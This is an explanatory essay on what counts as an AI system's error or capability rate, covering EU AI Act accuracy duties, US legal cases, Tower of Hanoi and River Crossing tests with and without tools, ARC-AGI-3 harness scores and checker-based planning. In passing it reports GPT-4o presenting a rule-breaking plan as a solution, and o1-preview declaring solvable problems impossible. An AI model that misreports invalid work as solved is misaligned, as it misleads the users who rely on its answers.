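The duty to declare accuracy applies to the system, and only if the system is high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must state the system's accuracy level and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Makers of general-purpose models have other duties, such as documenting the model for companies that build on it, but they don't have an equivalent duty to declare an accuracy level to users. If a company built a high-risk medical product on an OpenAI model, the company would have to declare the accuracy of the whole product, and OpenAI's own score for the model would not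 be enough.

An automatic checker, such as a rule engine or a second model, fits easily within a "machine-based system", but human reviewers fit less well. Article 14 treats human oversight as a set of measures that the provider builds into the system or that the deployer, here the hospital, carries out. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This suggests that the declared accuracy should describe the machine's output before the hospital's doctors correct it. The Act doesn't state this expressly, though, or settle how to count reviewers the provider employs.

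Article 15 doesn't prescribe a formula or a minimum score. A provider could declare errors per summary or per statement, or count only severe errors, as long as it named the metric and the level of accuracy was appropriate for the system's purpose.

Many products discussed here would fall outside the duty. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, or if it has a listed use, such as triaging emergency patients. A tool that only summarises records may meet neither condition. Legal research software is on the list when it is meant to help judges research and apply the law, but not when a law firm uses it to prepare a brief.

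The 2024 text applied Article 15 from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Article 15 would already apply to the listed uses under the original dates, but not for about another year under the proposed ones.

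### Two American cases from 2025

In the United States, general consumer law covers accuracy claims whether or not a product is high-risk. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content, barely better than chance. The final order, from August 2025, bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence.

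The FTC did examine the underlying model, alleging that it had been trained or adjusted to classify academic writing, whereas Workado had told customers that it drew on a wider range of material, including blog posts. This explained why the advertisement was misleading, but the test was whether the product achieved the advertised accuracy on the kind of text customers would give it. By the same reasoning, Pieces could defend a rate that included its checking model and its own reviewers, as long as hospitals received summaries of that quality.

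A court in Georgia went further and considered the user's behaviour. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation because ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against him and repeated it to a journalist, Frederick Riehl. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned Riehl about its limits, OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate output, and Riehl had checked the claim and did not believe it.

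The language model had hallucinated, and no checker had stopped the statement from reaching the user. OpenAI still won, because the court judged the statement in the context where Riehl read it. The ruling comes from a single trial court and concerns one person's reputation, so a company can't learn from it how to calculate an error rate. But it does suggest that advertising a very low rate carries a risk. While OpenAI could point to its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, a vendor that promises hospitals fewer than one severe error in 100,000 summaries would find it harder to argue that doctors should have expected errors.

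## Puzzle tests with and without tools: who moved the goalposts

Texas could hold Pieces to a hallucination rate because the company had published it. People arguing over whether AI can reason rarely make such precise claims, and each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts, or changing what counts as success after seeing the result. The accusation is easiest to examine where researchers have given the same puzzles to language models with and without tools.

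### Tower of Hanoi in text alone

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave four puzzles to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all far behind today's. The models had to answer in text and could not run code. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

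In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can't go to the third peg until all the others are on the middle one. The player therefore has to move n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk once, and then move the n − 1 disks back on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

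T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1

One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n take 2^n − 1, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves), and with a few more disks they solved none. Near that point they wrote out less reasoning, although they were far from their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

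They failed even sooner on River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. An actor may not be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. With three pairs the solution takes only 11 moves, yet most attempts failed.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test and questioned "whether our evaluations can distinguish reasoning from typing". At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi answer takes some 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. River Crossing with six or more pairs has no solution if the boat holds three people, yet models scored zero for not solving it. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, instead of all 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

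Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's comment, which had mathematical errors, but Shojaee and colleagues still dropped the puzzles it had objected to, Hanoi with more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs. Their main reply is that the token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before they ran out of space, and suggests that they chose to stop early.

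There is a duller explanation for part of the collapse. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, point out that small slips add up over a long answer. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes m moves without a mistake with probability p^m. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which is what one slip in every 150 moves would produce. The same slip rate at other sizes gives:

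| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

A model that is equally reliable on every move would therefore seem to fail abruptly at nine disks, where DeepSeek-R1 did collapse. This would also explain why giving the models the solution method didn't help, since their problem was carrying it out.

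Slips explain only some of the failures. Claude got more than 100 moves right on the 10-disk puzzle but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, so its slip rate rose with the size of the task. A slip rate low enough for Claude to finish 31 moves of Hanoi also can't explain failure on an 11-move River Crossing. That puzzle requires searching for legal moves, which the models did badly.

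### The same puzzles with Python

Khan and colleagues at Pfizer argue that the ban on tools caused the failures. They first had OpenAI's o4-mini solve River Crossing in text alone. It failed every nontrivial version, including one with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and sometimes answered that a solvable puzzle was "logically impossible".

Given a Python interpreter to run its code, o4-mini solved the five-pair puzzle by writing a search that tries every possible sequence of moves until one works. It then solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four, which has too many sequences to try them all. Its first plan for that version failed when it ran the plan in a simulation, so it switched to a method that moves the pairs together and tested that before answering.

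GPT-4o, an older model without the same training in reasoning, also had Python. It solved the puzzles with up to five pairs, but for 20 pairs it wrote a plausible plan that broke the rules and presented the result as a solution.

Khan and colleagues offer little evidence. They describe a handful of conversations with two models that Apple had not tested, and they give no success rates. They also say that the token limit makes failure inevitable at about 13 disks and that this matches Apple's results, but the models Apple tested had collapsed at seven to nine disks.

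Shojaee and colleagues answered the tools objection in a revised version of their paper. They wanted to assess reasoning, and well-known programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so a test with tools "would tell us nothing about their capacity for problem understanding". They compare the objection to a student's complaint about doing integrals by hand in an exam when software can do them. The teacher already has the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method.

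This is a good reply to Lawsen's 15-disk test, because Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model can recall the program instead of working it out. It is a weaker reply to Khan and colleagues, because GPT-4o and o4-mini had the same interpreter and only o4-mini solved the 20-pair puzzle. The plan and the test came from o4-mini, while Python only ran the code. The interpreter produced the answer to the five-pair puzzle, but it served as a checker on the 20-pair puzzle, where o4-mini's first draft failed in simulation before any user saw it.

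The two teams measured different things, so neither result refutes the other. Apple's test shows how reliably the models of early 2025 could carry out a long procedure in text, and the Pfizer test shows that at least one of them could complete it with tools. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools are worth testing when no known program solves the problem and the model has to devise one.

### Marcus on language models and symbols

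Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of large language models (LLMs), welcomed the Apple paper. In his June 2025 post *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he described it as "casting serious doubt into whether LLMs on their own could ever achieve AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can learn any skill a person can. He concluded that the paper "still looks to be basically correct". In another post, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus wrote, "I am not interested in a 'AGI' that can't do arithmetic".

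A month later, Marcus (2025) argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that different evidence supported his position. Neurosymbolic AI combines a neural network, which learns from data, with a symbolic system, such as ordinary code, which follows explicit rules. Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 is neurosymbolic whenever it calls a Python interpreter. He also cited a graph from the launch of xAI's Grok 4, which showed that the model scored much higher on a hard exam when it could use tools. Marcus wrote that symbolic tools, "once an anathema", make "a huge difference".

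Critics could say that the essay weakens Marcus's earlier claim. In June, he argued that language models were in trouble because they couldn't carry out a simple procedure, but in July he took the success of same-generation models with a code interpreter as further support for his view. Critics also asked why anyone should judge the language model alone, when ordinary chatbots already came with an interpreter.

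The written record mostly clears Marcus of moving the goalposts. The June post already included the words "on their own", and a 2018 paper had proposed to "integrate deep learning, which excels at perceptual classification, with symbolic systems". The theory also rules out a neural network that does as well without symbolic tools as with them. The charge does fit the remark about arithmetic, because a language model with an interpreter can do arithmetic. That objection no longer holds if the interpreter counts as part of the AI, as it does in the July essay.

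The July essay also quotes a supporter of neural networks, the pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2020 that "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything". In 2018 he had mocked hybrids and credited recent progress to "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". In 2023 OpenAI gave its models a code interpreter. Hinton didn't speak for OpenAI, so nobody reversed a position. But anyone who defends language models by citing what they can do with Python is defending a kind of system that Hinton had dismissed.

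Willison stayed out of this argument. He was interested in whether the models are useful, not whether they lead to AGI, and wrote that they "get even more interesting when you combine them with tools".

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The same dispute returned in 2026 over a test that models couldn't solve by recalling a known program. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces small games played on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. They are scored on how many moves they need compared with humans. At the launch that March, humans could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1%.

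The foundation's official ranking allowed no custom harness, software built around a model to manage its memory, tools and instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the test should measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the harness. In one trial with a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

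In August OpenAI objected that the official ARC-AGI-3 setup hurt its models' performance by discarding their reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under that setup. It scored 38.3% with two settings from OpenAI's own programming interface, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old parts of a long conversation, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 30.2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the test's designer, François Chollet, replied that companies could not use harnesses made for the benchmark, but could use different general settings open to every customer "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

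When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, the foundation tested it in the two setups that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter lets the model use the memory features its maker designed. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

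GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. It was the first model to reach 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), it did so only with the adapter. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

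| Model | Standard harness | With its maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard score is for comparing models from different companies, since they all play under the same conditions. It is also the only score that can still show progress, because the adapter score cannot go any higher. The adapter score indicates what a customer could get from the model with the features OpenAI sells alongside it.

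The adapter may also make the comparison with people fairer. A human player remembers the reasons for the last move, but on the standard setup a model loses them unless it has written them down. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning switched off, far more than it scored without the adapter at the highest reasoning setting. With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

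The adapter doesn't block or correct anything, so it isn't a checker, and it isn't a code interpreter either. ARC Prize tested a code interpreter separately, in a harness where Astra could run its own programs. Astra wrote a maze solver for one game and added modules for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize describes those results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools" and doesn't treat them as comparable with its human tests, where players had no interpreter or scratch pad.

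ARC Prize's testing policy now requires this kind of labelling. Under it, the foundation reports the two setups separately and names the one used for each result. Tools such as code execution are off by default, and the foundation declares any exception. It avoids web search because a search could leak the secret games, whereas the factual benchmarks avoid it for a different reason. The policy caps every run at $10,000, yet all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791, so the foundation evidently makes exceptions.

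### Astra's notes

Marcus found support in these results too. While playing, GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a shorthand it had made up, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a change to part of a game's machinery. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building symbolic models of the world.

The July 2025 essay was about a neural network joined to a separate program that handles symbols, but on ARC-AGI-3 Astra had no code interpreter, so the shorthand was part of the text the language model wrote. That supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful for reasoning. It also suggests that a network may be able to handle them without a separate symbolic system, which is closer to what Hinton's side had predicted. The matter isn't settled, because OpenAI has said little about how Astra works.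 Marcus complained about this and added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

### Three questions for a moved goalpost

Each result in these disputes applies to a particular model, with particular software around it, tested under particular rules. Someone who answers a claim about one such combination with a result from another is moving the goalposts.

If no one decides what counts as part of the model before the result comes in, people can pick whichever definition suits them. ARC Prize's table for GPT-6 Astra has twelve scores, from 17.5% to 99.9%, for two setups and six levels of reasoning effort, and a company that chose afterwards could call any of them Astra's score.

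If the boundary of what counts as the model differs between competitors, the gap between their scores reflects their software as well as the models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% that spread widely in September, including in TNW's own coverage. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard setup. The 92-point gap shrinks to 55 points if both models use the standard setup, and to 62 if both keep their reasoning. Astra was much better either way, but about a third of the advertised gap came from the software.

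Other companies' models can gain as much from a harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.16% to 99.95% with the company's harness. When both models use a harness, Astra's 99.9% gives it no lead over Opus 5, though it is far above Opus 5's official score.

OpenAI's launch page says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the setup in that sentence. A reader who remembered the March rules would take this for a result without a special harness. ARC Prize published the same number next to the 62.7%, so its readers could see that there were two measurements.

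Applied to the main claims in these disputes, the questions give mixed answers:

| Claim | Fixed before the result? | Same for all? | Replaced silently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: reasoning models collapse in text alone | Yes for the ban on tools, no for the puzzle sizes | Yes | No, the revised paper explains the changes |
| Khan and colleagues: tools remove the collapse | No, it was a reply | Yes, but for only two models | No |
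| Marcus: tools vindicate neurosymbolic AI | Yes for the call for hybrids, no for what counts as one | Doesn't apply | Partly, in the case of Astra's notes |
| Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8% | Only in outline, by Chollet in August | No | Yes |
| ARC Prize's paired scores | Yes for the standard setup | Yes for the standard setup only | No |

The third question matters most. Researchers often have good reasons to change a boundary after seeing a result, as Khan and colleagues did when they suspected that the ban on tools was the problem. ARC Prize changed its rules after a complaint from a company that stood to benefit, but it kept the old measurement and printed it beside the new one. Readers can judge such a change only if they can still see the earlier figure.

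A different boundary for each competitor can also be acceptable if everyone agrees to it in advance. In ARC Prize's open competition, entrants build their own systems, and the prize goes to the whole system. ARC Prize gave the first interim award to Tufa Labs, whose small language model plays by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026). Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Its use of code did not move the goalposts, because the rules had allowed code from the start.

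People who argue about AI in general can commit themselves in the same way. At the end of 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would manage ten specific tasks. Such a bet depends on its wording, which should state whether the AI may use tools.

The same three questions apply to claims about hallucination. OpenAI passes the third because it published its misconduct rates both with and without AutoReview. Pieces fails it, having cut its advertised limit a hundredfold without explaining why.

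## Is it fair to credit the whole system?

Publishing the error rates with and without a checker prevents anyone from quietly substituting one for the other, but people can still disagree about which is the AI's real error rate. Some researchers would judge the whole product because that is what people use, while others would judge the language model alone because the checker's reliability doesn't come from the model.

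### The case for judging the product

*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines a compound AI system as one that handles tasks using several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a search program or other tools. It defines an AI model as "simply a statistical model", such as a network that predicts the next piece of text. By this definition, the paid version of ChatGPT was already a compound system, since it could browse the web and run code. The software company Databricks had found that 60% of applications built on language models used retrieval-augmented generation.

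Zaharia and colleagues' main argument is about engineering. Suppose the best language model solves 30% of contest programming problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%. A system that has the same model write many programs, then uses software to test each one, might reach 80%. A developer would have little reason to build that system if customers looked only at the model's own score. They also consider it nearly impossible to guarantee through training that a model will avoid a given behaviour, whereas the surrounding software can filter its output or verify facts.

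This is a good reason to build checkers and measure what they achieve, but it doesn't justify calling the model hallucination-free. Zaharia and colleagues themselves write that "even the best LLMs still hallucinate".

They also give an example of how a system's score can mislead. When Google launched its Gemini model, it reported a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 86.4% for GPT-4. But Gemini had answered each question 32 times, and the software took the most common answer if enough of the answers agreed. GPT-4 had answered once, after seeing five worked examples. When Gemini did the same, it scored 83.7%, which was 2.7 points below GPT-4.

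In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay from AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners. One of their examples is phishing. A phishing email can look just like an ordinary work email, because the harmful part is the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model could refuse to write all such emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

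Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply directly to hallucination. Their essay is mainly about misuse and leaves out people's reliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, where they say that "studying models makes sense". Whether an email is harmful can depend on its context, but a wrong birthday is wrong whoever asks for it. Their argument does fit errors that depend on the user's situation, such as giving the 30-day appeal deadline for a case in which a federal agency is a party, where it doesn't apply. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment.

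A simpler argument for crediting the whole system is that people don't usually judge historians by what they can recite without their books, or reporters by the drafts they send to fact-checkers. But licensing boards do test doctors without references, partly because a doctor may have to act before looking anything up. An editor hiring a reporter from another magazine would also want to see the drafts, because the published articles reflect the work of that magazine's fact-checkers, who won't be coming too.

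Human help can also supply much of the skill. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote, mentions an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. The researchers see this as a sign that tests without people may underestimate how useful AI is. They add that the result will depend on the skill of the people involved, so the 86% isn't GPT-4's score alone.

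### Where the guarantee comes from

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that the guarantee that a plan works comes from the checker. They study automated planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. Blocksworld, a standard test, involves rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. Across their tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked.

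The "LLM-Modulo" design by Kambhampati and colleagues puts the language model in a loop with one or more checkers. The model proposes a plan, and a program called VAL checks whether each action is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal. If the plan fails, the model gets feedback and tries again. People help write the rules but take no part in the retries, partly because someone who keeps prompting until a plan works may be steering the model without realising it. The researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

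With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the success rate reached 82% in Blocksworld, compared with about 34% for GPT-4 alone. It was 70% in a delivery-planning test, but only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld that disguises the names of the actions and objects. Every plan the system released was valid under VAL's rules. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore say the system's soundness is "inherited" from its checkers.

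Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, later tried the same design with o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. The table gives the share of problems solved:

| Test | o1-preview alone | o1-preview with checker | o1-mini alone | o1-mini with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, long plans | 23.6% | 98.2% | 0.9% | 10.0% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 12.7% | 43.6% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
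| Graph colouring | 64% | 94% | 50% | 84% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | 1.7% | 41.1% |
| Trips to ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | 1% | 3.5% |

With a sound checker, the released error rate is zero in every row, whether the system solves 98.2% of the problems or 3.5%. A program that proposed plans at random would also have a rate of zero, so this result is not evidence about the language model.

The language model's contribution appears in coverage, the share of problems the system answers, rather than in the error rate. With the same checker, o1-preview reached 98.2% on Blocksworld but o1-mini reached only 10%. When a checker never passes a wrong answer, it deserves the credit for the absence of errors, and the language model deserves much of the credit for the answers.

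Even a sound checker catches only the kinds of error it tests for. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems that have no solution. It recognised 27 of them, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote an impossible plan for the other 54. The plan checker VAL would reject those 54. But in a disguised version of Blocksworld, o1-preview also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. VAL can't test that claim, because there is no plan to check. If the system passed such replies on to users, it would give them false statements even though its plan checker is sound.

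The claim that language models can't plan is no longer true of newer models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new planning tasks and no tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best conventional planning program, which solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, whereas a common older test had at most five. Gemini still solved 231 tasks when the researchers replaced all the names with random strings.

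The point about guarantees still holds, since Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to grade the plans after the models had written them. If a developer instead placed VAL between Gemini and the user, the same answers would give an error rate of zero among released plans, and the user would receive plans for 68% of the tasks.

### Tasks that have no checker

Critics also worry that people will take a low hallucination rate for the whole system as a sign that the network itself has improved, and expect similar reliability on tasks where no checker exists. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a wedding plan can look convincing as long as nobody has to carry it out. They also mention a news report that travel guides assembled from language models' output disappointed buyers who had expected usable plans.

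In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati adds that nobody can write a sound checker for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, which makes it easier to mistake a language model for a good critic on those tasks. Researchers can test a model's judgement where they do have a reliable checker, as with graph colouring. GPT-4 was no better at recognising correct colourings than at producing them. Its score fell when it reviewed its own answers, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and then gave a wrong one. *SymStep* (2026) describes a newer system that avoids this by having a logic program check every intermediate claim the model makes.

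Whether a low hallucination rate is evidence of a better network depends on how the developer used the checker. A filter added after training doesn't change the network, so the lower rate is no reason to expect better essays or medical advice from it. If the developer instead uses the checker during training, by rewarding outputs that pass, any improvement is in the network and remains when the checker is removed. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) notes that planning researchers have mostly used the plan checker VAL as a filter or repair tool and rarely as a training signal. It also cites evidence that gains from this kind of training don't always reflect stronger reasoning.

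The worry has some support. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to specify and grade automatically, and can therefore overstate or understate what AI does in practice. Developers can also build checkers most easily for those tasks.

But networks seem to be improving even without checkers. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how 12 models from a three-year period tried to reproduce the same piece of research. The result was hard to verify, yet the models made steady partial progress. One task can't establish a general trend, but it suggests that the critics have a stronger case against inferring network improvement from system rates than against the idea that networks are improving.

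### A buyer, a scientist and a forecaster

A third position is that what counts as part of the model should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. *AI Agents That Matter* separates model evaluation, which helps researchers learn which training changes improve a model, from downstream evaluation, which helps developers choose a product. A test that suits one purpose can be misleading when used for the other.

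One example in the paper is NovelQA, a benchmark that gives a model all its questions about a novel at once, which is fine for comparing models. A developer building a chatbot about novels might use it to choose between giving the model the whole book and retrieving only relevant passages. The two methods are about equally accurate, and retrieval costs half as much on NovelQA. But users normally ask one question at a time, and retrieval then costs less than a twentieth as much as giving the model the whole book.

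The same applies to error rates. Take o1-preview and its checker on the 110 long Blocksworld problems:

| Who is asking | What they want to know | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer | How often will the product give me a wrong plan, or no plan? | No wrong plans, and no plan for 2 of the 110 problems |
| A scientist comparing training methods | Which model plans better by itself? | o1-preview fails on 84 of the 110, o1-mini on 109 |
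| A forecaster | How reliable might the model be where no checker exists? | On the five tests above, it fails alone on 36% to 96% of problems |

All three answers are correct, but the buyer should also look at the price. Without the checker, o1-preview's answers cost $52 and included 26 valid plans, or $2 per valid plan, and a buyer would not know which ones were valid. With the checker, 108 valid plans cost $139, or $1.29 each. A careful buyer might use neither, because Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the easier Blocksworld problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each, at almost no cost.

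The scientist could also compare the two models with the checker running, provided both used the same one. But the result would reflect both how well each model writes a first plan and how well it uses feedback. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that the o1 models are better at both than earlier language models, though they could not see how the models used the feedback.

Forecasters have some reason to look at scores both with and without a checker. In planning, o1-preview scored 23.6% without a checker and 98.2% with one. In 2024, the lower score would have suggested that language models were a long way from writing long plans by themselves, but Gemini 3.1 Pro now does so on much harder problems. The higher score was arguably a better sign of what was coming, though this is only one case and the later tests were different. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at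 Georgetown University, suggests watching the research communities that build compound systems for early signs of what future models will be able to do.

Forecasters also need to know what the rest of the system contributed. An agent called STeP ranked first on WebArena, which tests agents on copies of real websites, with a score of 35.8%. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the tasks in the test. To find a Reddit user's profile, for example, STeP added a set ending to the web address. This would stop working if the site changed its addresses, so the score is weak evidence of how well an agent could use unfamiliar sites.

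One practical problem with choosing the boundary by purpose is that published figures reach people they weren't meant for. *AI Agents That Matter* observes that developers often consult benchmarks meant for comparing models when they choose products. A company could also choose whichever purpose gives it the lowest rate. The approach therefore works only if each figure comes with a statement of what it measures. Advertisements are aimed at buyers, so the system's rate is the right one for them, as long as they credit it to the product rather than the language model.

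### When a checker belongs to the system

Judging the whole system requires deciding what is part of it. Philosophers have asked a similar question about minds. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe Inga, who remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

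Clark and Chalmers give four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he automatically accepts what he reads there, and he consciously accepted the information at some time in the past. They consider it arguable whether the last feature is necessary.

Clark and Chalmers also answer the objection that the real mind is what remains when a person's tools are taken away, which is much like the critics' view of checkers. They have some sympathy with it and accept that the brain is worth studying separately. But they reply that what matters is whether the tool is reliably available, as a slide rule is to an engineer who always wears one.

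Adapted to AI, the first three features suggest these conditions for counting a checker as part of a system:

- The checker runs on every answer, not just on a sample or when the user asks for it.
- It can judge every kind of question the system answers. If it can't reach a verdict, the system withholds the answer.
- Its verdict takes effect automatically, and neither the language model nor the user can bypass it.

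For a checker, the fourth feature would mean that someone had reviewed its rules beforehand. Such a review affects how good the checker is, but a bad checker that always runs is still part of the system.

Lean meets all three conditions in Aristotle's work outside geometry, because a problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts the proof. Amazon's checks meet the third condition only if the customer's software withholds unconfirmed answers. LexisNexis's citation check fails that condition, since a missing link warns the user but leaves the statement in place. Review by a hospital's doctors fails it too, because they can approve a summary without reading it closely.

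The second condition can make a large difference. In the earlier filtering example, a checker cut the error rate from 30% to 2.3%. Suppose a fifth of the questions fall outside the checker's range and the system releases those answers unchecked. Out of 1,000 questions, users get 516 checked answers, 12 of them wrong, and 200 unchecked answers, 60 of them wrong. The released error rate is 10.1%, more than four times the advertised 2.3%.

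McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. A checked system's error rate similarly needs to be reported for a stated range of questions.

The analogy with Otto is limited because Clark and Chalmers were writing about belief, not error rates. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides their argument into a part about processing, such as using a calculator that someone always carries, and a more contentious part about beliefs. A checker is more like the calculator, but the four features come from the discussion of belief.

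Those features also don't require the notebook to be accurate. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who has written down 51st Street by mistake. The notebook is still part of his mind, so he has a false belief. Likewise, a company that counts a checker or database as part of its system can take credit for the errors the checker catches, but it should also count the right answers the checker blocks and any false entries in the database.

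Automatic trust is the feature of Otto's notebook that applies least well to a checker. Otto has to trust his notebook for it to guide what he does, but a checker is useful because it tests the language model's draft instead of accepting it automatically. If users trust the checked answer automatically, that may just be automation bias. Trust may not be necessary even for human memory. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* imagines Dotto, who always recalls people's names correctly but never trusts the names that come to mind. His memory still seems to be part of his mind. A better test for a checker is whether the system has to follow its verdict.

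Clark and Chalmers allow that in borderline cases there may be no definite answer about whether someone has a belief. This is less of a problem for error rates, because a developer can report the rate for all of a product's answers even if a checker ran on only 90% of them.

### What reporting proposals require

Several proposals would make the boundary easier to see, but few require developers to state it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) uses Anthropic's scheme for testing agents, which includes the harness, the transcript and the outcome. The paper stresses that the harness is "part of what is being tested", so a tester who follows the scheme has to treat the software around the model as part of the result. The transcript is a complete record of the trial. If it includes the drafts that a checker blocked, a tester can calculate the error rates for both drafts and released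 answers from the same run. The outcome is what happened, such as whether the agent booked a flight, not what it wrote about the booking.

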